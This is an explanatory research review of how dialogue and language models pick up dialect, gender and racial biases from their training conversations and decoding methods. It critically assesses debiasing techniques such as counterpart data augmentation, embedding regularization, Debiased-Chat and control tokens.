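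A score of 1.0 shows that a model consistently made the same choice when it had to pick between two writers, but even a slight preference can produce that result. Bui and colleagues also replaced the dialect passages with standard German full of random errors. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against the dialect than against the errors.

Germans tend to see dialect speakers as less educated but friendly. In the adjective task, models more often linked dialect with unfriendliness, so the prejudice they had learned was harsher in this respect than the human one. In the recommendation task, however, they treated dialect speakers as friendly.

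Bavarian speakers are not a racial minority, so a model can be biased against a dialect without any racial prejudice. Some of the penalty for AAE may also come from the high status of standard languages, but Hofmann and colleagues' test with Appalachian English suggests that status does not explain all of it.

Bui and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues report that naming the dialect often increased the bias. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, not a dialect, so this doesn't really contradict their result, although both papers present it that way. Developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans but not of "Alemannic German" or "African-American Vernacular English". Kondapally and colleagues' result is also less general than they suggest in their summary. The label increased the bias of two models when the prompt contained both tweets, but reduced bias when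 Llama and DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets separately.

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) compared models with people more directly. Straattaal ("street language") is an informal variety of Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. The researchers asked seven models to match Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names such as Mohamed and Thomas. Every model linked Straattaal with names that suggest a migration background, but the scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. People who did a similar task averaged 0.84.

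Such a link may reflect the fact that Straattaal developed in communities with many migrants, rather than prejudice. The models also rated standard Dutch more positively than Straattaal, but by less than people did. On a 100-point scale, the gap was 44 points for people, while the models' average gaps ranged from 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10 for GPT-5.1 to 29 for Gemma 3 27B, the largest of any model. Those averages include prompts that told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker, which made it rate Straattaal above standard Dutch, so the gaps would be larger without that instruction.

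The Dutch study also casts doubt on the idea that indirect tests reveal a hidden attitude. In 100 of 160 tests, people sorted every word according to the stereotype, apparently because they had noticed the categories and followed them deliberately. Models' results on indirect and direct questions were fairly closely related, but people's were not. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that both kinds of question may draw on the same learned associations in a model.

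This suggests a simpler interpretation of the "covert" racism that Hofmann and colleagues describe. Training may have changed GPT-4's answers to questions that mention African Americans but left its answers to questions about AAE texts mostly unchanged. This interpretation doesn't require an underlying racism that GPT-4's polite answers conceal. The harm to someone who writes in AAE would be the same either way.

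### How current models reply to AAE

Most newer studies ask models to judge a text or its writer, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the tone of replies. Haq and Saldías (2026) come closest to repeating that test in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to continue 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The instruction was in standard English in one condition and began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" in another. The AAE wording drew more negative replies, especially about politics and religion.

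The effect is in the same direction as the 2019 result, but the new test has some of the same weaknesses. All the AAE prompts used the same instruction, and Haq and Saldías did not try a casual instruction in standard English, such as "Hey, gimme a hand with this". The negativity was also about the topic of the reply, such as a religion, not the user. A model that answers casual requests more bluntly would give this result without any prejudice against the person asking.

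Even the measurement of tone remains unreliable with AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a test in which six open models labelled the sentiment of 17,479 real AAE tweets and their standard English versions. The labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. Another AI model had written the standard versions, so some of the differences could be changes in meaning. But for Gemma 3, agreement rose only from 85% to 87% when the test was limited to tweets that kept their label after translation into standard English and back, and whose translated AAE sounded natural to native speakers. Researchers who use a language model to score replies for pleasantness could therefore find a gap between dialects that comes from the scoring alone.

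Unlike the Twitter models, current models seldom answer in AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between Black Americans who knew each other well, and asked for the next turn. Between 5.0% and 7.5% of the models' turns contained at least one of five grammatical features of AAE, compared with 14% of the speakers' real turns. The human figure is approximate because it comes from only 100 turns. The models could recognise the dialect, though. Gemini with its reasoning mode on identified the features best but used them least.

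The tweets gave a similar result. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" pushed the models towards standard English most strongly.

Both stages of training probably contribute. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. They also report a finding from *Rejected Dialects* (2025) that reward models, which score possible replies during post-training, were on average 4% less accurate with AAE texts and often preferred standard English.

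It isn't obvious that assistants should use more AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE the chatbots used, and another study in which telling a model to match the user's dialect increased stereotyping. But current assistants tend to reply in standard English, which makes a harsh tone easier to interpret. The Twitter models may have sounded unpleasant after AAE words because they picked up the sender's slang and swearing. That explanation is weaker for an assistant that replies in standard English, so a harsher reply to someone who writes in AAE would be better evidence of prejudice than any count from 2019.

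## How far the replies copy or exaggerate the training conversations

A model exaggerates a stereotype if its replies contain more of it than the conversations it learned from. To check for this, researchers have to measure both in the same way. Liu and colleagues published no word counts for the tweets, so nobody can tell from their figures whether their Twitter models copied or exaggerated the stereotypes in them. Other researchers have measured stereotypes in conversations, and a few have compared those conversations with the replies of models trained on them.

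### The career-family association in conversations

In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained separate word vectors on seven collections of English totaling more than 65 million words and ran WEAT on each. The words for women and men were mostly pronouns and family terms, such as "she" and "mommy". The home words included "baby", "wedding" and "family", and the work words included "office", "job" and "money". A positive effect size means the words for women were closer to the home words and the words for men were closer to the work words.

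| Text | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Adults talking on the phone | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| Children talking to parents | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Parents talking to children | −0.13 | 0.80 |
| Books for adults | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| Books for children | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| Films and television for adults | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Films and television for children | 0.97 | 0.008 |

The phone calls most resemble a dialogue model's training data. They come from 1990 and 1991, when 543 adults held about 2,400 conversations on a set of 70 topics. The association was about as strong in these calls as in books.

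Parents talking to their children are the exception. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that these parents were mostly mothers talking about daily life at home, where phrases such as "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon" may be common. That is plausible, but the standard error is 0.40, so the true effect size could be anywhere between about −0.9 and 0.65. The gap between parents and children could also be due to chance.

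Word use in the same kind of conversation can also differ depending on who takes part. Prystawski et al. (2022) compared speech to and by girls with speech to and by boys in 4,875 conversations between young children and their caretakers. The differences in word use correlated strongly with the gender associations in word vectors trained on news and web pages.

A word-vector test can miss such differences in job interviews. Banerjee, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews*, transcribed 888 practice interviews that Indian coaching institutes had put on YouTube and trained word vectors on the transcripts. They got a WEAT score of 0.29, with men closer to career words and women to family words. They call the association statistically significant, but their margin of ±0.07 comes from repeating the training five times, which doesn't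 test whether the choice of words produced the result. If 0.29 is the usual effect size, randomly regrouping their sixteen career and family words would give a score at least that high more than a quarter of the time.

The questions themselves differed more clearly. About 4.2% of the questions to women were about gender equality, compared with 1.4% of those to men. Interviewers asked one woman, "What is the age of your kids?" and also asked who looked after them when she was away. Both questions can be asked without a male or female word, so WEAT cannot link them to the gender of the person being asked. A dialogue model trained on the transcripts could not make the link either, unless it could infer her gender from something else.

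### How often people mention men and women

It is easier to measure how often people mention each sex at all. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) counted male and female words in six collections of dialogue that researchers use to train models.

| Collection | Male words as a share of gendered words |
|---|---|
| LIGHT | 73% |
| Reddit | 70% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 66% |
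| Daily Dialog | 59% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 53% |
| ConvAI2 | 50% |

LIGHT comes from a text-based fantasy game. Paid online workers wrote its conversations by playing characters, such as a farmer or a witch, who each had a short description. The original characters included 258 males, 159 females and 1,460 of unclear gender. Male words were nearly three times as common as female words in the descriptions. Some of the content is stereotyped: one wife says "I spend my days cooking and cleaning", and her conversation with a merchant is mostly about cleaning.

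The male share doesn't measure the career-family association. People in ConvAI2 mention men and women equally often, but they could still talk about men's jobs and women's children. A model that copied this balance perfectly could therefore reproduce the stereotype.

### How picking the likeliest reply exaggerates a difference

A generative model calculates probabilities for the next word, and its developers choose how to turn those probabilities into a reply. One method, sampling, draws each word at random in proportion to its probability. Another, beam search, extends several possible replies word by word, keeps only the most probable ones at each step, and returns the most probable complete reply. Beam search therefore tends to find a reply close to the most likely one.

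Suppose that 100 people answer the message "My sister called" and another 100 answer "My brother called". These numbers are invented:

| Reply | After "sister" | After "brother" |
|---|---|---|
| "How are the kids?" | 30 | 20 |
| "How's the job?" | 20 | 30 |
| 50 other replies, from one person each | 50 | 50 |

A model that learned these proportions exactly and sampled its replies from them would ask about the kids 30% of the time for the sister and 20% for the brother. If the same model always gave the likeliest reply, it would ask about the kids every time for the sister and never for the brother, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

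A model that always picks the most likely reply can also hide or reverse a pattern. If the 30 people who asked about the sister's kids had each worded the question differently, the most likely single reply would be about her job. A rude reply that four people in 100 gave would never appear.

Rude replies became much rarer when Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) tried both methods in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*. They trained two generative models, HRED and VHRED, on Twitter conversations and scored the tweets and the replies with automatic programs.

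| | Bias score, from 0 to 3 | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 0.155 | 3.63% |
| HRED, sampling | 0.20 | 4.06% |
| VHRED, sampling | 0.216 | 3.60% |
| HRED, beam search | 0.09 | 0.21% |
| VHRED, beam search | 0.144 | 0.48% |

The models were about as offensive as the tweets when their replies were generated by sampling, but the same models were offensive less than a seventh as often with beam search. Anyone who tested only the beam-search replies might have concluded that the models had learned little offensive language.

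The tweets and the replies had broadly similar bias scores, which Henderson and colleagues take as a sign that the models encoded the bias in their training data. But the score measures slanted language in general, and two texts can be equally slanted about different things. The similar scores are therefore not evidence that the models copied either association.

Henderson and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to Liu and colleagues' generative model, which started with ready-made word vectors. They trained two language models on the same large text, starting one with ordinary word2vec vectors and the other with vectors altered to reduce gender bias. Both models continued text that began with stereotypically male or female occupations.

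With ordinary vectors, 75.5% of the gendered words were male after male-typed occupations and 71.5% after female-typed ones. With the altered vectors, 74.4% and 69.6% were male. The overall male share fell slightly, but the gap between the two kinds of occupation grew from 3.9 to 4.8 points. At least in this experiment, the models apparently learned most of the pattern from the training text, whatever vectors they started with.

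### Exaggeration in the LIGHT model

Dinan and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a model's replies and human ones. They trained a model on Reddit and then on LIGHT, generated replies with beam search, and compared them with people's replies to the same messages. When the person's reply contained female words but no male ones, nearly 78% of the model's gendered words were still male. In one case, a character had just given her name as Abigail, and the model continued, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

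The 78% figure alone is weak evidence of exaggeration, because a model that ignored the message and used male and female words in the same proportions as LIGHT would score 73%. The better comparison covers all the test messages. Dinan and colleagues give figures for four groups of messages, sorted by whether the person's reply contained male words, female words, both or neither. Weighting each group by its size, and assuming that replies are about equally long, gives a male share of gendered words of about 88% for the model and 73% for people.

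The same test covered two other models, one trained only on Reddit and the other trained on Reddit and then on ConvAI2 instead of LIGHT. When people's replies contained only female words, male words made up 53% and 52% of these models' gendered words. Across all the messages, the shares were 74% and 71%, close to the 73% for people.

So beam search doesn't always exaggerate. The model trained on ConvAI2 also used far more male words than female ones, although the two were equally common in that dataset. Much of this is probably because the test messages came from a world full of kings and knights. A model's replies depend on the message as well as the training data, so a fair comparison between people and models has to use the same messages for both.

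*BOLD Dataset and Metrics for Measuring Biases in Open-Ended Language Generation* reports that most of the three language models it tested showed more social bias than Wikipedia text written by people. This is a less direct comparison of output with training text, because models that also learned from other sources could show more bias than Wikipedia without exaggerating their own training text.

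Newer models can also give everyone in a group a trait that only a majority has. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini described 50 white people and 50 Black people and made all of them Christian, although many Americans in both groups have another religion or none. But closely related models can lean in opposite directions. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found that GPT-5.4 made 60% of the characters in its stories women, while GPT-5 Mini made 60% of its characters men. If the two models learned from similar text, that text alone cannot explain the difference.

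### One model trained on six communities

Another way to study copying is to train the same model on different conversations. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) made six versions of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each version on 1.5 to 2.8 million pairs of posts and comments. The pairs came from forums about share trading, cryptocurrency, Covid-19, resistance to Covid measures, Islam and Christianity.

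They then asked each version questions such as "What do you think about African Americans?" and used a program to rate the tone of the replies from −1 to 1. The table shows how much more positive the average reply was about white people than about Black people, and about Christians than about Muslims.

| Training conversations | White minus Black | Christian minus Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-Neo) | 0.070 | 0.130 |
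| Cryptocurrency | −0.013 | 0.038 |
| WallStreetBets (share trading) | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Covid-19 posts across Reddit | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| NoNewNormal (against Covid measures) | 0.067 | 0.137 |
| Ummah (Muslim forum) | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| ChristianChat | −0.001 | 0.236 |

On religion, the models seem to copy their training conversations. Training on the Christian forum nearly doubled the gap in favour of Christians, while training on the Muslim forum reduced it by about three-quarters.

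The racial results do not show that the model learned a preference for white people from these communities, because the original GPT-Neo already had a gap of 0.070 and none of the six versions had a larger one. Any racial preference that remained may have come from the earlier training. There were about 890 replies per group on average, so differences of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

Wald and Pfahler conclude that researchers can measure a community's bias by training a model on its conversations. This assumes that the model copies the community faithfully, but they did not check this against the tone of the posts themselves. Their tone ratings are also unreliable. One reply insulted women's intelligence, but the rating program gave it a strongly positive score of 0.65.

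### A test that found no significant gender or race bias

The result for DialoGPT, Microsoft's model trained on Reddit, seems to contradict the idea that dialogue models reproduce whatever people say. Reddit certainly contains stereotypes, and VentureBeat's *Researchers quantify bias in Reddit content sometimes used to train AI* describes a King's College London study that used word vectors to find gender and religious bias in Reddit communities.

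For *REDDITBIAS*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) searched Reddit for comments that mentioned a group together with a stereotype about it. Their annotators judged 2,081 of 2,976 comments about women and 2,620 of 3,000 comments about Black people to be biased. These high shares don't show how common such comments are on Reddit, because the search was designed to find them.

The researchers then took short biased phrases from the comments and swapped the group, for example by replacing "woman" with "man". They wanted to know which version DialoGPT found more probable, which they measured with perplexity:

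perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the probabilities of all the words)^(1 ÷ number of words)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001. The inverse of that is 10,000, and its fourth root, 10, is the perplexity. On average, the uncertainty at each step is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means that the model assigns the phrase a higher probability.

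For each kind of bias, Barikeri and colleagues removed phrases with extreme perplexities and calculated a t-value:

t = (average perplexity of biased phrases − average perplexity of swapped phrases) ÷ standard error of the difference

A negative t-value means that DialoGPT assigned higher probability to the stereotyped versions. The t-values were negative and statistically significant for the two religious comparisons, Jews with Christians and Muslims with Christians. The t-value for gender was negative but not significant. The t-value for race was positive, the opposite direction from the stereotype, but also not significant.

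Barikeri and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because DialoGPT's developers had removed comments with offensive phrases from its training data. Racism may often involve such phrases, whereas a comment that links Jews with greed can use ordinary words. This explanation is reasonable, but testing it would require retraining the model without the filter.

Perplexity may also have hidden an association, because it depends on the probability of every word, including the word for the group. Suppose that, in DialoGPT, "he" is twice as probable as "she" at the start of a phrase, but "nurse" is twice as probable after "she is a" as after "he is a". "She is a nurse" and "he is a nurse" would then have the same perplexity, even though the model associates nurses with women. This is a realistic concern, since 70% of the gendered words in Dinan and colleagues' Reddit data were male.

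The race test has a similar weakness. One of its swaps replaces "african american" with "anglo american", a phrase few people use. A model could assign the second version a lower probability for that reason alone, which would look like bias against African Americans. Other swaps could have the opposite effect. Comparing only the probability of the stereotyped word, given the group, would avoid much of this problem.

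The gender test also covers only part of the career-family association. Its stereotyped words include "nurse", "secretary", "cleaning" and arts words such as "poetry" and "drama", but no general family words such as "children" or "wedding". One published example of gender bias calls someone's girlfriend "selfish and a drama queen". The search probably found that comment because "drama" was on the list as an art form.

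Tests of the text DialoGPT writes gave a different result. *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020) scored this text for regard, meaning how favourably it portrays the person it mentions. The average score was 0.31 for female names and 0.35 for male names. The gap is small but far larger than random divisions of the text would produce (z-score 12.2). The paper also reports a larger racial gap.

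The two findings are compatible, because a model might not favour openly stereotyped statements about women but still write slightly less favourable things about people with women's names. Barikeri and colleagues also had only about 250 test phrases each for gender and race, so they could have missed a small effect. Their result is evidence against a strong preference for open gender or racial stereotypes in DialoGPT, but it doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally in its replies.

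### Names in BlenderBot

Smith and Williams generated conversations between two copies of BlenderBot, in which the first copy always began with "Hi! My name is" and a name. They compared about a million of these 12-turn conversations according to whether the name was typical of women or men.

Words that were unusually common after women's names included "mom", "home", "waitress", "fashion" and "shop". "Salesman", "finance", "accountant" and "engineering" were more common after men's names, as were most occupations. This is close to the career-family association, although it concerns the people taking part in a conversation, not people they mention. Some of the differences seem to be quirks, such as the appearance of "broccoli" among the 25 words most overused after women's names.

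Overall, the conversations differed little between women's and men's names. A program that tried to identify the gender of the name from the conversation was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. It did a little better with names that belong almost exclusively to one sex, which suggests that the model had learned how strongly people associate each name with women or men.

Smith and Williams also compared the conversations with the American workforce. Occupations with more women tended to have a larger share of their mentions in conversations with women's names. The correlation was 0.58, so the workforce figures account for about a third of the variation. This could mean that BlenderBot learned a real pattern from people talking about their jobs. But they did not count the same occupations in the training conversations, so we cannot tell from the correlation whether BlenderBot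 copied, weakened or exaggerated what people had said.

The researchers conclude that larger models tend to be more biased. The largest version, with 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest bias on both measures, but the version with 400 million parameters had less bias than the one with 90 million when the program guessed the gender of the name. The occupation correlations for the smaller versions, 0.20 and 0.02, also partly reflect how the researchers handled missing data. When a small model never mentioned an occupation, they assumed an even split between women's and men's names, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

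A perplexity test gave a clearer result for BlenderBot than for DialoGPT. On two sets of sentence pairs about gender, the largest version assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in 63.8% and 61.5% of cases. Yahia and colleagues' results for Pythia show that the wording of such sentences can move the figure away from 50% even in an untrained model. But the smallest BlenderBot scored only 59.4% and 55.0% on the same pairs, so wording is unlikely to explain all of the largest version's departure from 50%.

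For race, Smith and Williams compared the second copy's responses to names typical of Asian American and Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic and white people. Of all the replies that used the phrase "pretty name", 57% followed Black names and 7% followed white ones. The figures for "beautiful name" were 38% and 2%. Counting pleasant words would therefore make the model appear to prefer Black names.

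The model's compliments on Black names may be a sign that it treated the names as unusual. After "Latonya", it called the name pretty, asked how to pronounce it, and then said it had never heard of anyone with that name. Black names also preceded 96% of the uses of "real name", often in discussions of whether the name was real. These names probably appeared less often in its training data, which would fit the evidence that Black names are rare in large collections of text.

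But percentages like these can depend on very few names. White names accounted for 92% of the uses of "that name", and Smith and Williams traced this mainly to an odd reply in capital letters that the model gave to "Martha".

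## Removing the associations by changing the data or the training

If the Twitter models learned from conversations to link women with family, balancing those conversations should weaken the link. Researchers developed such methods to repair biased models, but changing only the conversations also tests where the bias came from. Changing how a model learns is a weaker test because it can remove a bias regardless of its cause.

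### Adding a swapped copy of each exchange

Liu and colleagues tried counterpart data augmentation (CDA) on their generative model. They copied every training exchange that contained a word from their lists, replaced each listed word in the message and the reply with its counterpart, and added the copy to the training set. For example, if the training set contained "My sister called" with the reply "How are her kids?", they would add "My brother called" with the reply "How are his kids?"

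In the earlier invented example, 30 people asked about the kids after "My sister called" and 20 did so after "My brother called". Adding the copies brings both counts to 50. The counts for questions about the job also become equal, so the training set no longer links either question more to one sex than to the other.

The training set grew from 2,580,433 exchanges to 4,197,883, so about 63% of the original exchanges contained a listed word. Liu and colleagues give only one total, and it probably belongs to the race version, whose list includes common words such as "the" and "this". That share would be surprisingly large for gender words such as "she" and "husband".

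They then repeated their tests on the retrained models. The last column of the table shows their other method, word embedding regularization. The figures are words per 1,000 replies:

| | Unmodified | CDA | Regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family words, male / female messages | 21.6 / 35.1 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Career words, male / female messages | 3.4 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Pleasant words, standard / AAE messages | 122.6 / 104.3 | 112.8 / 112.3 | 206.7 / 207.1 |
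| Unpleasant words, standard / AAE messages | 80.8 / 134.0 | 50.6 / 50.3 | 4.6 / 4.7 |

With CDA, none of these gaps was statistically significant. But the model also used only about a tenth as many family words as before. Balancing doesn't explain that drop, because swapping "mother" for "father" replaces one family word with another. The retrained model had probably learned different stock replies. Even with so few family words, the test would have detected the original gap. If family words had remained 60% more common after female messages, the Z statistic would have been about −8.

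The racial result is more convincing in this respect, because the model used about as many pleasant words as before. The model's tone towards women improved less. Female messages still drew significantly more offensive replies than male ones (37.3% against 35.8%), and the gap in positive replies roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.19 percentage points.

The experiment suggests that the conversations caused the gap. The retrained model had the same design and also started with ready-made word vectors, so those vectors were not enough to produce the gap. But CDA gives "he" and "she" the same replies and also makes the two words equally common. For race, the copies make "dis" as common as "this". The original racial gap could therefore have come from how people answered messages with AAE words or from how rarely the model saw such words, and CDA would have closed it either way.

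### When balancing made the gaps larger

In their second study, Liu and colleagues tried CDA on models trained on Twitter and on Reddit's film forum. On Twitter, the gaps in career and family words again stopped being significant. On Reddit, both grew:

| Words per 1,000 replies | Male messages | Female messages |
|---|---|---|
| Career words, unmodified | 202 | 138 |
| Career words, CDA | 321 | 797 |
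| Family words, unmodified | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Family words, CDA | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The career gap also reversed, and the model now used far more career words about women. Swapping leaves career words almost equally common after "he" and "she" in the training data, so it can't have created a gap of that size there. The gap probably came from the model's repetitive replies. With CDA, the share of distinct words in its replies fell even further, from 0.158% to 0.106%. The whole career gap could be explained by the model giving one stock sentence containing "office" in reply to an extra half of the female messages.

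This also weakens the original Reddit result. If a model trained on balanced conversations can still show a large gap, the gap in an unmodified model need not reflect anything people said. Liu and colleagues describe CDA's performance as unstable, and some of that instability may be chance variation between training runs.

Barikeri and colleagues tried four methods of reducing bias in DialoGPT, which had shown no significant gender or racial bias on their test. One, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), trained the model further on stereotyped phrases from Reddit and on copies that named the dominant group instead. The other three added a penalty for bias to the training. On gender and race, all four tended to push the model towards the opposite stereotype, linking "nurse" with "father" and "criminal" with "caucasian", and a few of these reversed effects were significant. CDA did remove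 DialoGPT's significant religious biases, and the model's ability to generate replies barely changed.

For retrieval models, Liu and colleagues suggest deleting biased replies from the store, though they did not test this. Deletion would remove insults but do little about the career-family association, because "How are the kids?" is a harmless reply, and the stereotype lies in choosing it more often when the message is about a woman.

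### What word swapping misses

Liu and colleagues' list has no pair for "him", which causes errors in the training copies as well as the test messages. "I love her" becomes "I love his", and an exchange rewritten to be about a woman can still contain "him". Software that labels parts of speech can fix the pronouns, but other errors depend on meaning. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) ran a popular swapping program on the biography of a woman named Memory with a bachelor's and a master's degree, and it produced "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Liu and colleagues' list also pairs "bachelor" with "spinster" and "masters" with "mistresses".

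Tokpo and Calders trained a model to do the rewriting. They started with the output of a swapping program, used one language model to find words that looked out of place and another to replace them, and discarded texts whose gender had not changed. They then trained their model on the remaining pairs of original and rewritten texts. On biographies, its texts were hardly more fluent than those from the best swapping program (perplexity of 59.7 against 59.8, where lower is more fluent). On online comments, the improvement was larger, from 109.5 to 92.8. But the original comments scored 100.8, so the model was probably correcting typing errors as well as swapping gender.

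First names are a more serious omission for the career-family association. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) applied CDA to text and trained word vectors on the result. Plain swapping barely changed the career-family effect size on WEAT, which went from 1.74 to 1.79 for news text and from 1.88 to 1.87 for Wikipedia. The test uses names such as Kevin and Donna, which the program did not swap.

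They fixed this by swapping names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each sex in American records and paired names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one sex. Pairing "James" with a rare name like "Sybil" would have made "Sybil" a new marker of male contexts. They also replaced the original text with its swapped version in about half of the documents, which avoids duplicating everything.

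With both changes, the career-family effect size for news text fell only to 1.45, which was still highly significant. WEAT measures how cleanly the names separate rather than how far apart they are, so the names could have moved much closer together without lowering the score much.

Liu and colleagues used the same word list to balance the conversations and to build the test messages, so their results can't show whether dialogue models stay biased on words outside the list, such as names. A CDA model that treats "he" and "she" alike might still mention weddings more often after a message about Donna than after one about Kevin.

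Hall Maudslay and colleagues also object to the pair "manager" and "manageress". "Manager" has become neutral, and treating it as the male form teaches a model the association that the swap was supposed to remove.

### Making paired words identical

Liu and colleagues' other method leaves the conversations alone and adds a penalty to the training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

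new loss = ordinary loss + k × Σ ‖e(w) − e(w′)‖

Here e(w) is the vector for a listed word such as "he", e(w′) is the vector for its counterpart "she", and the bars mean the straight-line distance between them. The sum runs over all the pairs, and *k*, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.5, is the weight given to the penalty.

The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) are about 2.8 apart, so they would add 1.4 to the loss, and 120 such pairs would add about 170. Guessing blindly among 30,000 words gives an ordinary loss of only about 10 per word. Training therefore pushes the paired vectors together until they are nearly identical.

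Once "he" and "she" have identical vectors, "he has a cute laugh" and "she has a cute laugh" are the same input, and the model gives both the same reply, which is why every gender gap fell to exactly zero. The racial gaps did not quite reach zero, perhaps because many entries on the race list pair a phrase with a single word, such as "very good" with "supafly".

The effect of regularization is not evidence about what caused the difference between the replies, because regularization would remove any difference, justified or not, whatever its source. It also leaves the model unable to use information that people expect it to use. In the second study, the regularized Twitter model gave the same reply to messages about a sick boy and a sick girl: "I don't think she is. I just don't think she is."

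On Reddit, regularization raised the rate of offensive replies to 48.1% for both sexes, from 21.3% for male messages and 27.3% for female messages. The share of distinct words, a measure of variety, fell from 0.76% to 0.52% on Twitter but rose on Reddit.

### Debiased-Chat and the features it keeps

In their second study, Liu and colleagues built Debiased-Chat to avoid such identical replies. They wanted a model whose replies about men and women still differ, but only in acceptable ways. The method has two stages.

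They first trained a program to split a sentence into two lists of numbers. The first list, of 200 numbers, was meant to hold acceptable gender features, such as the word "actress", and the second, of 800, was meant to hold everything else. A decoder had to rebuild the sentence from both lists. Two other programs, called discriminators, each used one of the lists to predict whether the sentence was about a man or a woman. Training rewarded splits that made the prediction from the first list accurate and the prediction from the second inaccurate. Another pair of discriminators predicted the sentence's other words, and training used them to keep the sentence's content out of the gender list.

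In the second stage, the dialogue model wrote replies, the program split them, and two new discriminators guessed the gender. The model's loss had three parts:

L = L(reply) + L₁ + L₂

L₁ = −log(probability that the first discriminator gives to the correct gender)

L₂ = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

L(reply) is the ordinary loss for predicting what the person actually wrote, and *p* is the second discriminator's probability that the reply is about a man. L₂ is lowest when *p* is 0.5, where it equals −0.69. At 0.9 it is −0.33. A low total therefore requires a reply whose gender is obvious from the acceptable features and impossible to guess from the rest. (The published formula for L₂ has the opposite sign, which would reward a confident guess. That is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the aim correctly.)

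On Twitter, Debiased-Chat used 3.5 family words per 1,000 replies to male messages and 3.8 per 1,000 replies to female ones. Neither this gap nor the gap in career words was significant. Its replies were more varied than the unmodified model's on both sites, and about as similar to what people had written. They were also less often offensive.

The test was not entirely independent, though. Liu and colleagues kept training the model until it passed the same kind of fairness test on a separate set of messages, so it was likely to pass this one too.

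The Reddit result for career words is doubtful. The averages were 150 and 113 per 1,000 replies, a relative gap nearly as large as before, yet the reported p-value is 0.22. If no reply contained more than one career word, the Z statistic would be about 13. For the p-value to be right, a typical career word would have to appear in the same reply as around a hundred others, so either the model was stuck repeating a word or one of the figures is wrong.

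The method also depends on someone deciding which gender features are acceptable, which Liu and colleagues did with a filter. They trained the splitting program only on sentences that mentioned one sex, and removed every sentence that was offensive or strongly emotional or that contained a career or family word. They treated whatever distinguished men from women in the remaining sentences as acceptable.

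The filter is too strict because it removes plain statements of fact such as "my mother is a nurse". It also lets through stereotypes about looks as long as the sentence isn't too emotional, and L₁ then rewards the model for using them. In replies that Liu and colleagues present as a success, Debiased-Chat said of a sick boy, "He is a very handsome man," and twice called a sick girl "a beautiful woman".

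Others can use this method with their own definition of bias by filtering the sentences differently, but whoever writes the word lists still chooses the definition.

### New conversations and control tokens

Dinan and colleagues compared CDA with two other methods on dialogues from the fantasy game LIGHT. They measured male and female words rather than the career-family association.

One method was to collect better conversations. Dinan and colleagues paid workers to rewrite existing character descriptions for the other sex, which avoids the errors of automatic swapping, and to invent new characters. They asked for strong, diverse and unstereotyped descriptions, but the workers still created three times as many men as women, so the researchers discarded the new male characters. Workers then wrote 507 dialogues with the more balanced cast, after being told to assume that the sexes were equal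 in the characters' world. These dialogues added about 6% to the dataset.

The other method uses control tokens. Before training, a program sorted every reply into one of four groups, according to whether it contained male words, female words, both or neither, and attached a token for the group to the message. The model learned which replies go with which token, so a developer can control the kind of reply by choosing the token.

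The table gives the male share of gendered words in the replies. The first column combines the published figures for the four groups, weighted by their size:

| | All messages | Messages where the person's reply had only female words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 0% |
| Unmodified model | 88% | 78% |
| CDA | 68% | 56% |
| New dialogues | 83% | 72% |
| Control tokens | 77% | 3% |
| All three methods | 75% | 7% |

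The control tokens look the most accurate, but this test gave them an advantage. Each token was based on the reply that a person had actually given, so the model's input already indicated whether to mention a man or a woman. A developer has no such reply when a chatbot is talking to a stranger. The experiment does show that the tokens work. When Dinan and colleagues used them to request only female words from the combined model, between 7% and 16% of its gendered words were male, whatever the message.

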